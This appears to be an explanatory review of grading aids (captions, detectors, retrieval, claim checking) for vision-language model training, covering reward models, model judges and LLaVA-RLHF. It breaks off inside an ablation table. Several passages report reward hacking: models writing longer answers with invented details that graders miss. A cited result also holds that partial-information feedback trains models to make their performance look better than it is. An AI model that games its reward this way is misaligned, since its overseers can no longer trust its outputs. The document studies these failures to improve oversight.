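# Giving Graders Extra Evidence in Vision-Language Training: Captions, Detectors, Text Recognition, Retrieval and Claim Checking

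## How vision-language models are graded, and where evidence can be added

Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and draft descriptions of medical scans. Once a model can answer questions about an image, developers usually train it further on grades. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores or ranks them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a reward model (a model trained on preferences to score answers), or a model judge (a general model prompted to score or compare answers).

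When a grader overlooks a false statement about the image and rewards it, training leads the model to produce more statements like it. Researchers have therefore tried giving graders evidence beyond the image and the answer, such as human-written captions, the output of an object detector (a vision model that reports which named objects are in an image and where), web pages, or a radiologist's report. Some methods add no new facts and instead split the answer into single claims, which are easier to check.

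### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A photograph shows a motorcycle parked at the side of a road with nobody on it. When asked for the gender of the person riding the motorcycle, one model answers that the rider is a woman. Another answers that the image does not contain enough information, because it shows only a parked motorcycle. Both answers appear in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The second is plainly better, though it is flawed because it goes on to discuss what gender "the rider" might have.

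Sun and colleagues told crowdworkers comparing such answers to choose the one with fewer hallucinations, and to use helpfulness only to break ties. Each choice produces a preference pair made up of an image $I$, a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The pair does not record that the word "woman" was the problem, or that the rater hesitated.

Developers collect thousands of pairs and fit a reward model $r$ to them, which turns an image, a question and an answer into a single number. For each pair, fitting lowers this loss:

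$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss can't detect a wrong label, so if the rater picked the answer with the invented woman, training raises that answer's score just as much as it would raise a correct answer's.

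The reward model then stands in for the rater. Reinforcement learning adjusts the vision-language model, written $\pi$, so that its answers earn high scores, and charges it for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(I,x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is necessary because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and an unrestrained model soon writes answers unlike them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human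 feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) for the same reason.

Two algorithms do most of this work. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which keeps each update small: once the probability of an output has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, pushing it further in the rewarded direction brings no more gain. In language-model training, PPO usually relies on an additional network that predicts how much reward to expect, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a comparison among siblings. Its algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one question and gives each answer the weight

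$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Dropping the value network saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, but GRPO often needs many more samples per question because its training signal comes entirely from comparing them.

Suppose four answers to the motorcycle question earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token of the two good answers gets a weight of +1 and every token of the two bad ones gets −1, even the tokens that were true. Now suppose the grader cannot tell answers that invent a rider from answers that correctly describe an empty saddle, and it gives all four the same reward. Every difference from the mean is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as "an image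 in the prompt is not an image in the learning signal" in *Same Reward, Different Skills*.

DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the objective above and solve it on paper. The best possible model turns out to be the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled, which means that one can read the reward back off the probabilities. The rescaling factor is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels, which leaves a loss in terms of the model alone:

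$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)$$

Lowering the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline, and puts the most weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute. Nobody grades fresh answers during a round of DPO, so any evidence meant to help the grader must be used by the time the pairs are labeled.

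All of these methods raise the grade, which is only a stand-in for accuracy. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not improve what the reward was meant to measure, and a model can do it without any intent. If raters or reward models give higher grades to a confident tone, training will make the model sound more confident, whether or not its descriptions improve.

### What counts as a hallucination

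Sun and colleagues told their raters that hallucinations are inaccuracies that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), who built a dataset of such errors in four languages, use a stricter definition in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*. They count any content that the image contradicts or fails to support, including factual claims that nobody could verify from the image. If a grader has a search engine, a good web page can settle whether a claim about the history of a building in the photograph is a hallucination under the first definition, but under the second the claim counts as one even if the page confirms it. Mickus and colleagues exempt expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because they consider hedging desirable when a model cannot be sure.

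They also separate correctness from coverage, the share of what is in the image that an answer mentions. A cautious three-word answer may contain no hallucination and still be useless, but a grader that checks only for errors will score it highly.

Early classifications of hallucinations covered errors about objects, attributes and relations. Later work added finer categories, such as miscounting and misread text. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, their report on a hallucination-detection competition.

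| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The answer mentions something that is not there | A rider on the parked motorcycle |
| Attribute | The object is there, with a different property | "The dress is red", when it is blue |
| Count | The number is wrong | "Two cars", when there is one |
| Relation | The objects are there, in a different arrangement or interaction | "Mirror above the sink", when it hangs by the door |
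| Text | The answer misreads writing in the image | A speed limit of 30 becomes 80 |

Papers draw the borders between these kinds of error differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the source of the dress and car examples, classes a false claim that a cup is on a table as an attribute error. *HalLoc* (2025) treats the position of a single object as an attribute and the relative position of two objects as a relation. *HalluScope* (2026) splits numbers in a similar way, so miscounting the chairs is one kind of error and wrongly claiming that there are more chairs than tables is another. *HalLoc* also counts a nonexistent object as a single error, without adding errors for its colour and position. Without such a rule, a grader that counts errors might penalise an answer three times for an invented red car on the left but only once for an invented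 car.

The choice of aid depends largely on the kind of error. An object detector can help check which objects are present and sometimes how many there are. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image, can help catch misread signs and labels. Neither helps much in deciding whether a man is holding an apple or standing beside it.

### Why graders miss them

A reward model often begins as a copy of the model it will grade, with a new output layer that produces a number instead of words. The copy has the same image encoder, and therefore the same visual weaknesses. If the encoder blurs small print, the model may misread a label and the reward model can't detect the error. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason their plain reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. A separate model used as a judge isn't a copy of the graded model, but its vision may also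 be weak.

Human raters see images better than automated graders do, but they tire sooner. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists lack of interest, fading attention and time pressure among the causes of simple rating mistakes, and notes that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners. Long answers make these problems worse. A detailed description of a street scene can contain twenty statements, and a rater has to check them all to find the one about a bicycle that isn't in the image.

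Sometimes the picture doesn't contain the evidence a rater needs. Another photograph that Sun and colleagues print shows an airport with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Their reference answer (the trusted text that a model's answer is compared against) identifies it only as an airport in Houston, while one model's answer names George Bush Intercontinental. Houston has more than one airport, so a rater without a map or a web page can only guess whether the model is right. Raters can also lack the expertise to judge an answer. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* gives the example of an answer that puts a tumour at 3 mm when the CT scan shows 1 mm. Most crowdworkers could not detect that error by looking at the scan.

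Casper and colleagues place these difficulties under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models effectively with limited resources. They consider carelessness and missing information tractable, meaning that better ways of collecting feedback could address them. They see fundamental limits in tasks that people cannot judge well even with full information and plenty of time, and in the fact that a persuasive answer can mislead its rater. This division suggests that extra evidence is most likely to help when the grader lacked a fact or the time to find it, and less likely to help when the grader would not know how to use the fact.

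Missing information can bias grades as well as add noise. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what they judge and who choose, imperfectly, according to what they believe happened. They prove that under certain conditions, training on such feedback is guaranteed to produce a model that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or does both. The airport answer suggests how this could happen with images. A specific name seems more helpful than "an airport in Houston", so a rater who cannot check it has reason to reward it.

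### Where evidence can enter

There are five places along the route from answer to trained model where a developer can put extra evidence.

- The reward model's input. The reward model reads additional text next to the image, both while it learns from pairs and while it scores new answers, as with the human-written captions in LLaVA-RLHF. The model in training does not get this text, so it cannot simply copy from it.
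- The labelling of pairs. Evidence, or an easier way of checking, helps to decide which answer wins. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, for instance, have a labeler model (the model whose grades produce the pairs) answer yes-or-no questions about single claims. Afterwards only the verdict remains.
- A rule that adds or subtracts reward. If a question has a known answer, such as "yes" or option B, a few lines of code can compare and deduct. A rule can also work from a list of detected objects, or charge for length.
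- Tools that the grader calls. Here nobody prepares the evidence in advance. The grader enlarges part of the image, runs OCR or searches the web while it is grading, and may of course pick the wrong tool or misread the result.
- A human rater's screen. The rater sees search results, or a machine's verdict on the answer, and still makes the choice. The danger is that the rater stops checking and copies the machine.

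The evidence added in each of these places can be incomplete, wrong or irrelevant. Five captions of a kitchen may all leave out the clock on the wall, and a grader that relies on them could mark down an answer that mentions it. Detectors miss objects and report ones that are not there. A retrieved web page can be about a different airport from the one in question.

The central question is what a grader can verify with an aid that it cannot verify without one. The cleanest test is to have the same grader score the same answers with and without the aid, then compare both sets of grades with careful human judgment. Many papers instead report that the model trained on the aided grades hallucinates less. This is weaker evidence about the grader, because a model can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less.

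## Model judges tested with and without the image

The simplest way to test whether a model judge uses an image is to remove the image and count how many verdicts the judge still gets right. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, did this with judges that read two answers to a question about an image and pick the better one. The pairs of answers came from two public benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge (7,756 pairs) and VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs that smaller models tend to get wrong). People had already marked the better answer in each pair. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the marked answer, so guessing scores 50%.

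### Taking the image away

The image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. Write $y_w$ for the answer people preferred, $y_l$ for the other one, and $f$ for the judge's pick:

$$\mathrm{IRS} = \Pr\big[f(I,x,y_w,y_l)=y_w\big] - \Pr\big[f(x,y_w,y_l)=y_w\big]$$

The image reliance score is the number of percentage points a judge's accuracy drops when the image is removed, so a judge that needs the image for many of its correct verdicts gets a high score. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by only 0.99 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, from 66.45% to 65.46%, and by 3.20 points on VL-RewardBench, from 61.12% to 57.92%. The highest image reliance score among six judges was 4.02 points, for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B on VL-RewardBench. Two open models from the LLaVA family did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

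Nobody can check an answer about the colour of a laptop without seeing the laptop, so the judges must have based most of their correct verdicts on the answers themselves.

### Preferring the answer that offers more

Zou and colleagues trace the problem to informativeness, which they define as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. One of their photographs shows a park bench, and the question is what the park is called. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely claims it is inscribed on the bench. The model judge picks the second answer.

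To measure this tendency, they had GPT-4o choose the more informative answer in every pair from the text alone, with instructions to disregard correctness. People who did the same task on 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o 91% and 94% of the time. Zou and colleagues then split the pairs according to whether the answer people preferred was also the more informative one. The informativeness bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups:

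$$\mathrm{IB} = \mathrm{Acc}(y_w \text{ more informative}) - \mathrm{Acc}(y_l \text{ more informative})$$

A judge that does equally well in both groups has a bias of zero. These are the accuracies on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in per cent:

| Judge | All pairs, with image | All pairs, no image | Preferred answer is more informative | Preferred answer is less informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
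| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 29.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 33.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy falls by 59.0 points when the more informative answer is the wrong one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's falls by 40.6. Zou and colleagues give this as the range across models, although their full results run from 29.5 points for Phi-4-multimodal to 60.2 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. As the last column shows, GPT-4o gets only about a quarter of those pairs right, while random guessing would get half.

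The benchmark's overall scores don't show this because the less informative answer is preferred in only 32% of its pairs. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score about 68%, slightly above the 67.63% reached by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested. When they removed pairs so that each kind made up half the set, accuracy fell to around 55%. This is consistent with the table for GPT-4o, whose scores on the two kinds of pair, 85.3 and 26.3, average 55.8.

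Informative answers are usually longer, and earlier work had found that model judges favour longer answers. To control for length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and verbiage that added no information, and kept only pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge dropped from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length explains part of the bias but not most of it.

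Their interpretation of the split is somewhat loose, because they assume that correctness decided every pair in which people preferred the less informative answer. In one of their own examples, the question is what fills a balloon, and the more informative answer loses because it doesn't answer the question. A judge could notice that without looking at the picture. They also corrected by hand the human labels they considered mistaken before scoring the judges, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with published ones for the same benchmarks.

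### Answering correctly and judging wrongly

Weak vision doesn't explain some of these errors. When Zou and colleagues put the park question directly to the model that had judged it wrongly, the model replied that the image shows no name. They also asked GPT-4o what is written at the top of the left page of an open book, and it read the title correctly. When it judged answers to the same question, it rejected the one with that title and preferred a long description that gave a photo caption as the heading and placed the title on the opposite page. Phi-4-multimodal described a laptop as black, then preferred an answer that called it silver.

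Zou and colleagues say that judges often behave this way, and they support the claim with worked examples but give no rate. It is therefore unclear how much of the 59-point gap comes from judges that could read the image and how much from judges that misread it. The cause affects which aid to choose, because a judge that misreads a label needs the label's text, while one that reads the label and then rewards a false description of it may need only a procedure that makes it compare the two.

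Their remedy, BIRCH, is a procedure of that kind, with no tools and no outside facts. It has three steps:

1. The judge revises each candidate answer against the image. It fixes errors, removes claims that the image doesn't support, and notes why it removed them.
2. It merges the two revised answers into one, which Zou and colleagues call the anchor.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and picks the better one.

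Suppose an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, but the image doesn't show clearly which model it is. The anchor would describe it as a commercial airliner and include a note that the exact model can't be confirmed from the image. In the third step, the judge receives that correction as text. The first two steps run in a single call, so BIRCH needs two calls where an ordinary judge needs one, and it takes about twice as long (7.47 seconds per pair against 3.87 for the model timed).

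GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.45% to 75.78% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.12% to 66.95% on VL-RewardBench. Gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points across the eight judges and two benchmarks. The weaker LLaVA models gained least, which makes sense because a judge has to spot an error before it can correct it. When GPT-5 rated the anchors for correctness, those from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those from LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. The original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21.

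Two simpler aids did not work nearly as well. GPT-4o scored 65.79%, slightly below its unaided result, when it first captioned the image and then judged with the caption beside it. It scored 65.14% when it first answered the question itself and used that answer as the reference. Both aids fail because the judge writes the text without looking at the candidates, so it leaves out details that they mention. The caption of the park did not include a visible name, and the judge accepted the invented name. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the opposite mistake when using its own answer as the reference. That reference mentioned only a Volkswagen's make, so the judge marked down an answer for suggesting that the car was electric or hybrid, although a charging cable was plugged into it.

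BIRCH also leaves much of the problem unsolved. On pairs where the less informative answer is better, GPT-4o improved from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B reached 50.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 52.0%. In one failure, a chart showed 5,200 million likes and the more informative answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor, then rejected the correct answer because it did not match.

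### What a low score can and cannot show

Zou and colleagues describe judges as "nearly blind to images" in the heading for their first result. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) caution against quickly drawing such conclusions from a low score, though they mainly criticize a different test, which edits the image instead of removing it.

Take a bar chart and a written chain of reasoning which claims that the tallest bar is blue, when it isn't. A good judge marks the reasoning down. Now recolour the bar so that the claim becomes true, and leave the reasoning alone. A judge that reads the chart should change its verdict. Judges also change verdicts for no good reason, so Khanbayov and Kurban subtract the rate at which that happens when they merely re-encode the image without altering its content:

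$$\mathrm{VGS} = \Pr[\text{verdict changes after the edit}] - \Pr[\text{verdict changes after re-encoding}]$$

They call this the Verdict Grounding Score. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and so does one that looks at the chart but misses the new colour, because it also keeps its old verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound. The score is the same whether the judge never perceived the edit or perceived it but gave more weight to what it expected to see.

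They add a detection test on the unedited image to tell the two judges apart. The judge scores a correct chain of reasoning and a copy with one false visual claim, and the detection rate is how often the correct version scores higher. Both versions read equally well, so a judge that ignores the image can't tell which is correct and should not exceed 50%. A judge that scores above 50% is using the image, regardless of its Verdict Grounding Score.

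The two tests together also give an estimate of how many edits the judge missed. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images on which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, $\pi_2$ the same share for edited images, and $\Delta$ the rate of verdict changes after re-encoding. If a verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading matches the claim, the detection rate equals $\pi_1$. The verdict on the false claim changes exactly when the judge reads the edited image correctly, so the Verdict Grounding Score is $\pi_2 - \Delta$. Subtracting one from the other gives

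$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{detection rate} - \mathrm{VGS}) - \Delta$$

GPT-4o, for instance, averaged 0.65 on detection and 0.43 on the Verdict Grounding Score. Subtracting the changes after re-encoding from that 0.22 gap leaves 0.13 for missed edits. The derivation also assumes that a judge that misreads the original image doesn't read the false value instead. That assumption fails in two of the four datasets, where there are only two possible values, so the estimate is rougher there.

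Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets, which makes 36 combinations. The detection rate was above 50% in 27 of them. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits whose original detail it could read. In six combinations, the detection rate was above 50% but the Verdict Grounding Score was below 0.20, low enough that someone might reject the judge. In one of these six, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on ScienceQA preferred the correct reasoning every time but had a Verdict Grounding Score of exactly 0.

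That example is harder to interpret than it sounds. The ScienceQA set has only 22 items, and judges without any image reached detection rates of up to 0.64 on it, though with so few items that could be luck. Khanbayov and Kurban also found that Llama's average raw score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 in response to the edits. The score rarely crossed the cut-off that turned it into a verdict, so the test recorded no change even though the judge had responded to at least some of the edits. This is still a false alarm, but failure to perceive the edits is not the main cause.

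The perceptibility confound doesn't carry over to the image reliance score, because a missing image is not a subtle edit that a judge might overlook. Khanbayov and Kurban have two other objections to comparing accuracy with and without the image. One is that judges may react to the mere absence of an image. The four proprietary judges they tested changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it came from a different question, which suggests that a missing image affected them more than a wrong one.

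The other objection is that subtracting two accuracies can hide changes that cancel out. If, out of 100 verdicts, removing the image makes 15 correct ones wrong and 14 wrong ones correct, the image reliance score is 1 point, although 29 verdicts changed. A low score therefore shows that the image added few net correct verdicts on that set of pairs, but it doesn't show that the judge ignored the image.

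Zou and colleagues' own data also suggest that the judges made some use of the image. Informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points when they removed the image, so the image had been limiting the bias to some extent. The image also helped more on pairs where the richer answer was wrong. "Nearly blind" is therefore too strong, but the informativeness result still holds because it doesn't depend on what the judge perceived. Even with the image, GPT-4o chose the richer, wrong answer in about three out of four of those pairs. If such a judge supplied the training pairs, it would reward confident invention whether or not it noticed the invention.

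### Supplying a useful image, or a useless one

The size of an image reliance score also depends on how much of the answer the text reveals. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions whose text reveals very little. Judges see outputs of competing computer-vision methods, cut from published figures, and choose the best one on a named criterion, such as sharpness or completeness. The correct answer is the output that the source paper's authors claimed was best. On these 309 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.9% with the images and 31.1% with blank tiles, close to the 32.2% expected from guessing. The difference is 39.8 points, compared with about 1 point for GPT-4o in the earlier test. The models differ as well as the tasks, but the candidates in *VisionQ* are themselves images, so a judge has no richer text to rely on.

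For 205 of the questions, the original figure also included a reference image, such as the photograph from which each method had reconstructed a 3D shape. The standard test leaves it out. Vu and colleagues put it back for six judges, along with the full wording of the question, which had little effect by itself:

| Judge | Change in accuracy with the reference image (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | +9.8 |
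| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | +9.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +8.3 |
| MiMo v2.5 | +5.9 (could be zero) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −8.8 |

This comes close to the clean comparison of a grader with and without its aid, because little changes except the evidence. In one 3D reconstruction example, two of the six judges agreed with the authors in the standard test, and all six did when they were given the input photograph. Two human raters also improved on the 79 questions they answered both with and without the image, one from 58.2% to 64.6% and the other from 43.0% to 55.7%.

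The smallest judge got worse, so a relevant aid doesn't help a grader that can't handle the extra input. The answer key is also only the authors' opinion of their own methods. When Vu and colleagues deleted the criterion and asked only which output was better, the six judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy. The judges were looking at the images, but they were mostly judging general quality.

Another way to help a judge that reads images poorly is to give it a description of the scene in place of the image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, showed judges an agent's moves in a simple grid world and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Each successful run was paired with a nearly identical one that failed. GPT-5.4 accepted the success and rejected the failure in 46.9% of 98 pairs when it worked from rendered images, and in 76.5% when it received the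 simulator's own record of the state. Much of its difficulty therefore came from extracting the facts from the images, though it still got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong when given those facts. Photographs don't come with a perfect record of their contents, so this result is closer to an upper limit on how much a textual aid could help than to a forecast.

All of these aids were relevant to the question, but *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the extra input should make no difference. Its test, MIST, has 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be literal or figurative, such as "kicked the bucket". The judge chooses one of four labels to show which sense applies and how strongly. Each sentence is shown with an image of the correct sense, an image of the opposite sense, or no image, and the instructions tell the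 judge to ignore any image.

Across thirteen judges, adding an image of the correct sense changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding an image of the opposite sense changed 19.4%. Deleting the instruction to ignore the image, while keeping the image, changed 11.6%. Where the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went in the direction of the sense shown. Agreement with human annotators changed little, from 54.4% without an image to 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one.

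A fifth of the labels changed while accuracy stayed the same, which illustrates the arithmetical objection to the image reliance score. However, both kinds of image did relate to the phrase, and Omar and colleagues did not measure how often a careful person's labels would change under the same treatment. The result still suggests a control for any study of grading aids. If a caption or a list of detected objects changes a judge's verdicts, some of the changes may come simply from having more input. Giving the judge a caption from the wrong image would show how many.

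### How old the judges are

| Study | Judges tested |
|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.6-34B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, Phi-4-multimodal |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, VisualPRM-8B |
| Vu and colleagues, reference-image test | GPT-5.3-codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiMo v2.5, Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Gemma-4-31B |
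| Omar and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulator-state test | GPT-5.4 |

None of these judges is a frontier model as of October 2026. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash come closest, and every judge Zou and colleagues tested is at least a generation older. Newer judges seem to read images better. In Khanbayov and Kurban's study, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average Verdict Grounding Score, 0.70 compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o, and it detected 87% of false visual claims, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. In MIST, adding an image changed about 10% of GPT-5.2's labels and about 40% of those from the much older Qwen2-VL-7B. But better vision doesn't necessarily remove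 informativeness bias, because GPT-4o could read the book title and still chose the answer that got it wrong. None of the other four studies measured this bias, so its size in the newer judges is unknown.

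## Human-written captions given to the reward model: LLaVA-RLHF

GPT-4o judged no better after writing its own caption of an image, partly because its caption couldn't add details it had missed, as a person's caption can. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues trained a reward model that took human-written captions as input alongside the image. They called the method Factually Augmented Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (Fact-RLHF) and used it to train the vision-language model LLaVA-RLHF.

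### Ten thousand comparisons for $3,000

LLaVA, the open model that Sun and colleagues built on, learned to discuss images from about 158,000 conversations written by GPT-4. GPT-4 never saw the images. It worked from captions and labelled boxes marking where objects were, and some of what it wrote didn't match the images. Sun and colleagues trained a new version, LLaVA-SFT+, on 98,000 of these conversations and 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. They kept the other 60,000 conversations for the stages that use grades.

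The fine-tuned model wrote new versions of the last answer in 10,000 of the held-out conversations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared two answers at a time. The comparisons cost about $3,000, or 30 cents each. The workers saw the image, the conversation and both answers, but no captions. If both answers contained hallucinations, they had to pick the one that was less wrong.

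In one of the worked examples in the instructions, which shows a cat on a couch, the label contradicts the explanation. The first answer wrongly places the cat's paws under its chest. The explanation identifies this error and describes the second answer as factual, but the label names the first answer as the one with fewer hallucinations. If the workers saw the example in this form, it could have misled them.

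Training did not enforce the rule that helpfulness should only break ties. Sun and colleagues fitted one reward model to all the choices, so each answer got a single score in which extra helpfulness could offset an invented detail. They mention a separate honesty model as future work.

### Longer answers instead of truer ones

In LLaVA-RLHF's first experiments with an ordinary reward model, reinforcement learning made the answers longer without making them more accurate. Longer answers left more room for invented details, which the reward model sometimes failed to detect.

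Developers of text models had dealt with reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons as the model changed. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive, and they doubted that more comparisons would do much for a reward model that couldn't see the problem. They already had another source of information. Many of their images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs for which people had written five captions per image. Others came with questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require outside knowledge, where annotators had written three short rationales explaining each correct answer. Fact-RLHF adds this text to the reward model's input:

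| Part of the input | Plain RLHF | Fact-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Included | Included |
| Factual information | None | Five COCO captions or three A-OKVQA rationales |
| Question | Included | Included |
| Answer to score | Included | Included |

If $c$ stands for this text, which the reward model reads in training and scoring alike, the loss from ordinary preference training becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,c,x,y_w) - r(I,c,x,y_l)\big)$$

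Both answers in a pair come with the same captions, so anything the captions add equally to both scores cancels out. The captions can lower the loss only if the reward model learns to compare each answer with them.

If one caption for the parked motorcycle reads "an empty motorcycle by the road", an answer that describes a woman riding it conflicts with the caption. If the workers usually rejected answers like that, the reward model can learn that a conflict with the captions is a bad sign and apply this to images where its own vision fails. But if the workers let such answers win, the reward model learns that the conflict doesn't matter. At best, then, captions help the reward model reproduce the choices of workers who looked carefully, but they can't correct a worker's mistake.

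### Points for correctness and length

Fact-RLHF also changes the reward with a few fixed rules. The reinforcement learning stage used 50,000 questions from the LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2, another dataset with human answers. The A-OKVQA and VQA-v2 questions have known answers, so a program can check the model's choice. A correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong or irrelevant one earns nothing, so the rule works as a bonus, although Sun and colleagues call it a correctness penalty. An incomplete answer loses 8 points.

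The length rule divides the number of tokens in the answer by 896, the maximum allowed, and multiplies the result by a coefficient that depends on the type of question:

| Type of question | Coefficient | Effect on a 200-token answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −2.2 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −8.9 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.6 |

These amounts are large compared with the reward model's own scores. Cutting a description from 200 tokens to 100 saves about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, human raters should prefer an answer that scores 4.5 points above another in about 99% of comparisons. If the rule's points are added to the reward model's score, the model being trained could gain a lot of reward by writing less, whether or not the captions exposed an error.

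For complex reasoning, the sign is reversed, so longer answers earn slightly more. Complex reasoning also improved most on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of answer quality, rising from 95.0 for the 7B version of LLaVA-SFT+ to 109.5 for LLaVA-RLHF (7B means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). A text-only GPT-4 scores each answer by comparing it with one GPT-4 wrote, and 100 means the two are equally good. Because this judge can't see the image, it would have trouble noticing if longer answers contained more invented details.

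### What the ablation compares

An ablation removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Sun and colleagues trained the 7B model in several ways and tested it on LLaVA-Bench and on MMHal-Bench, their own hallucination test, which is scored from 0 to 6:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
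| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

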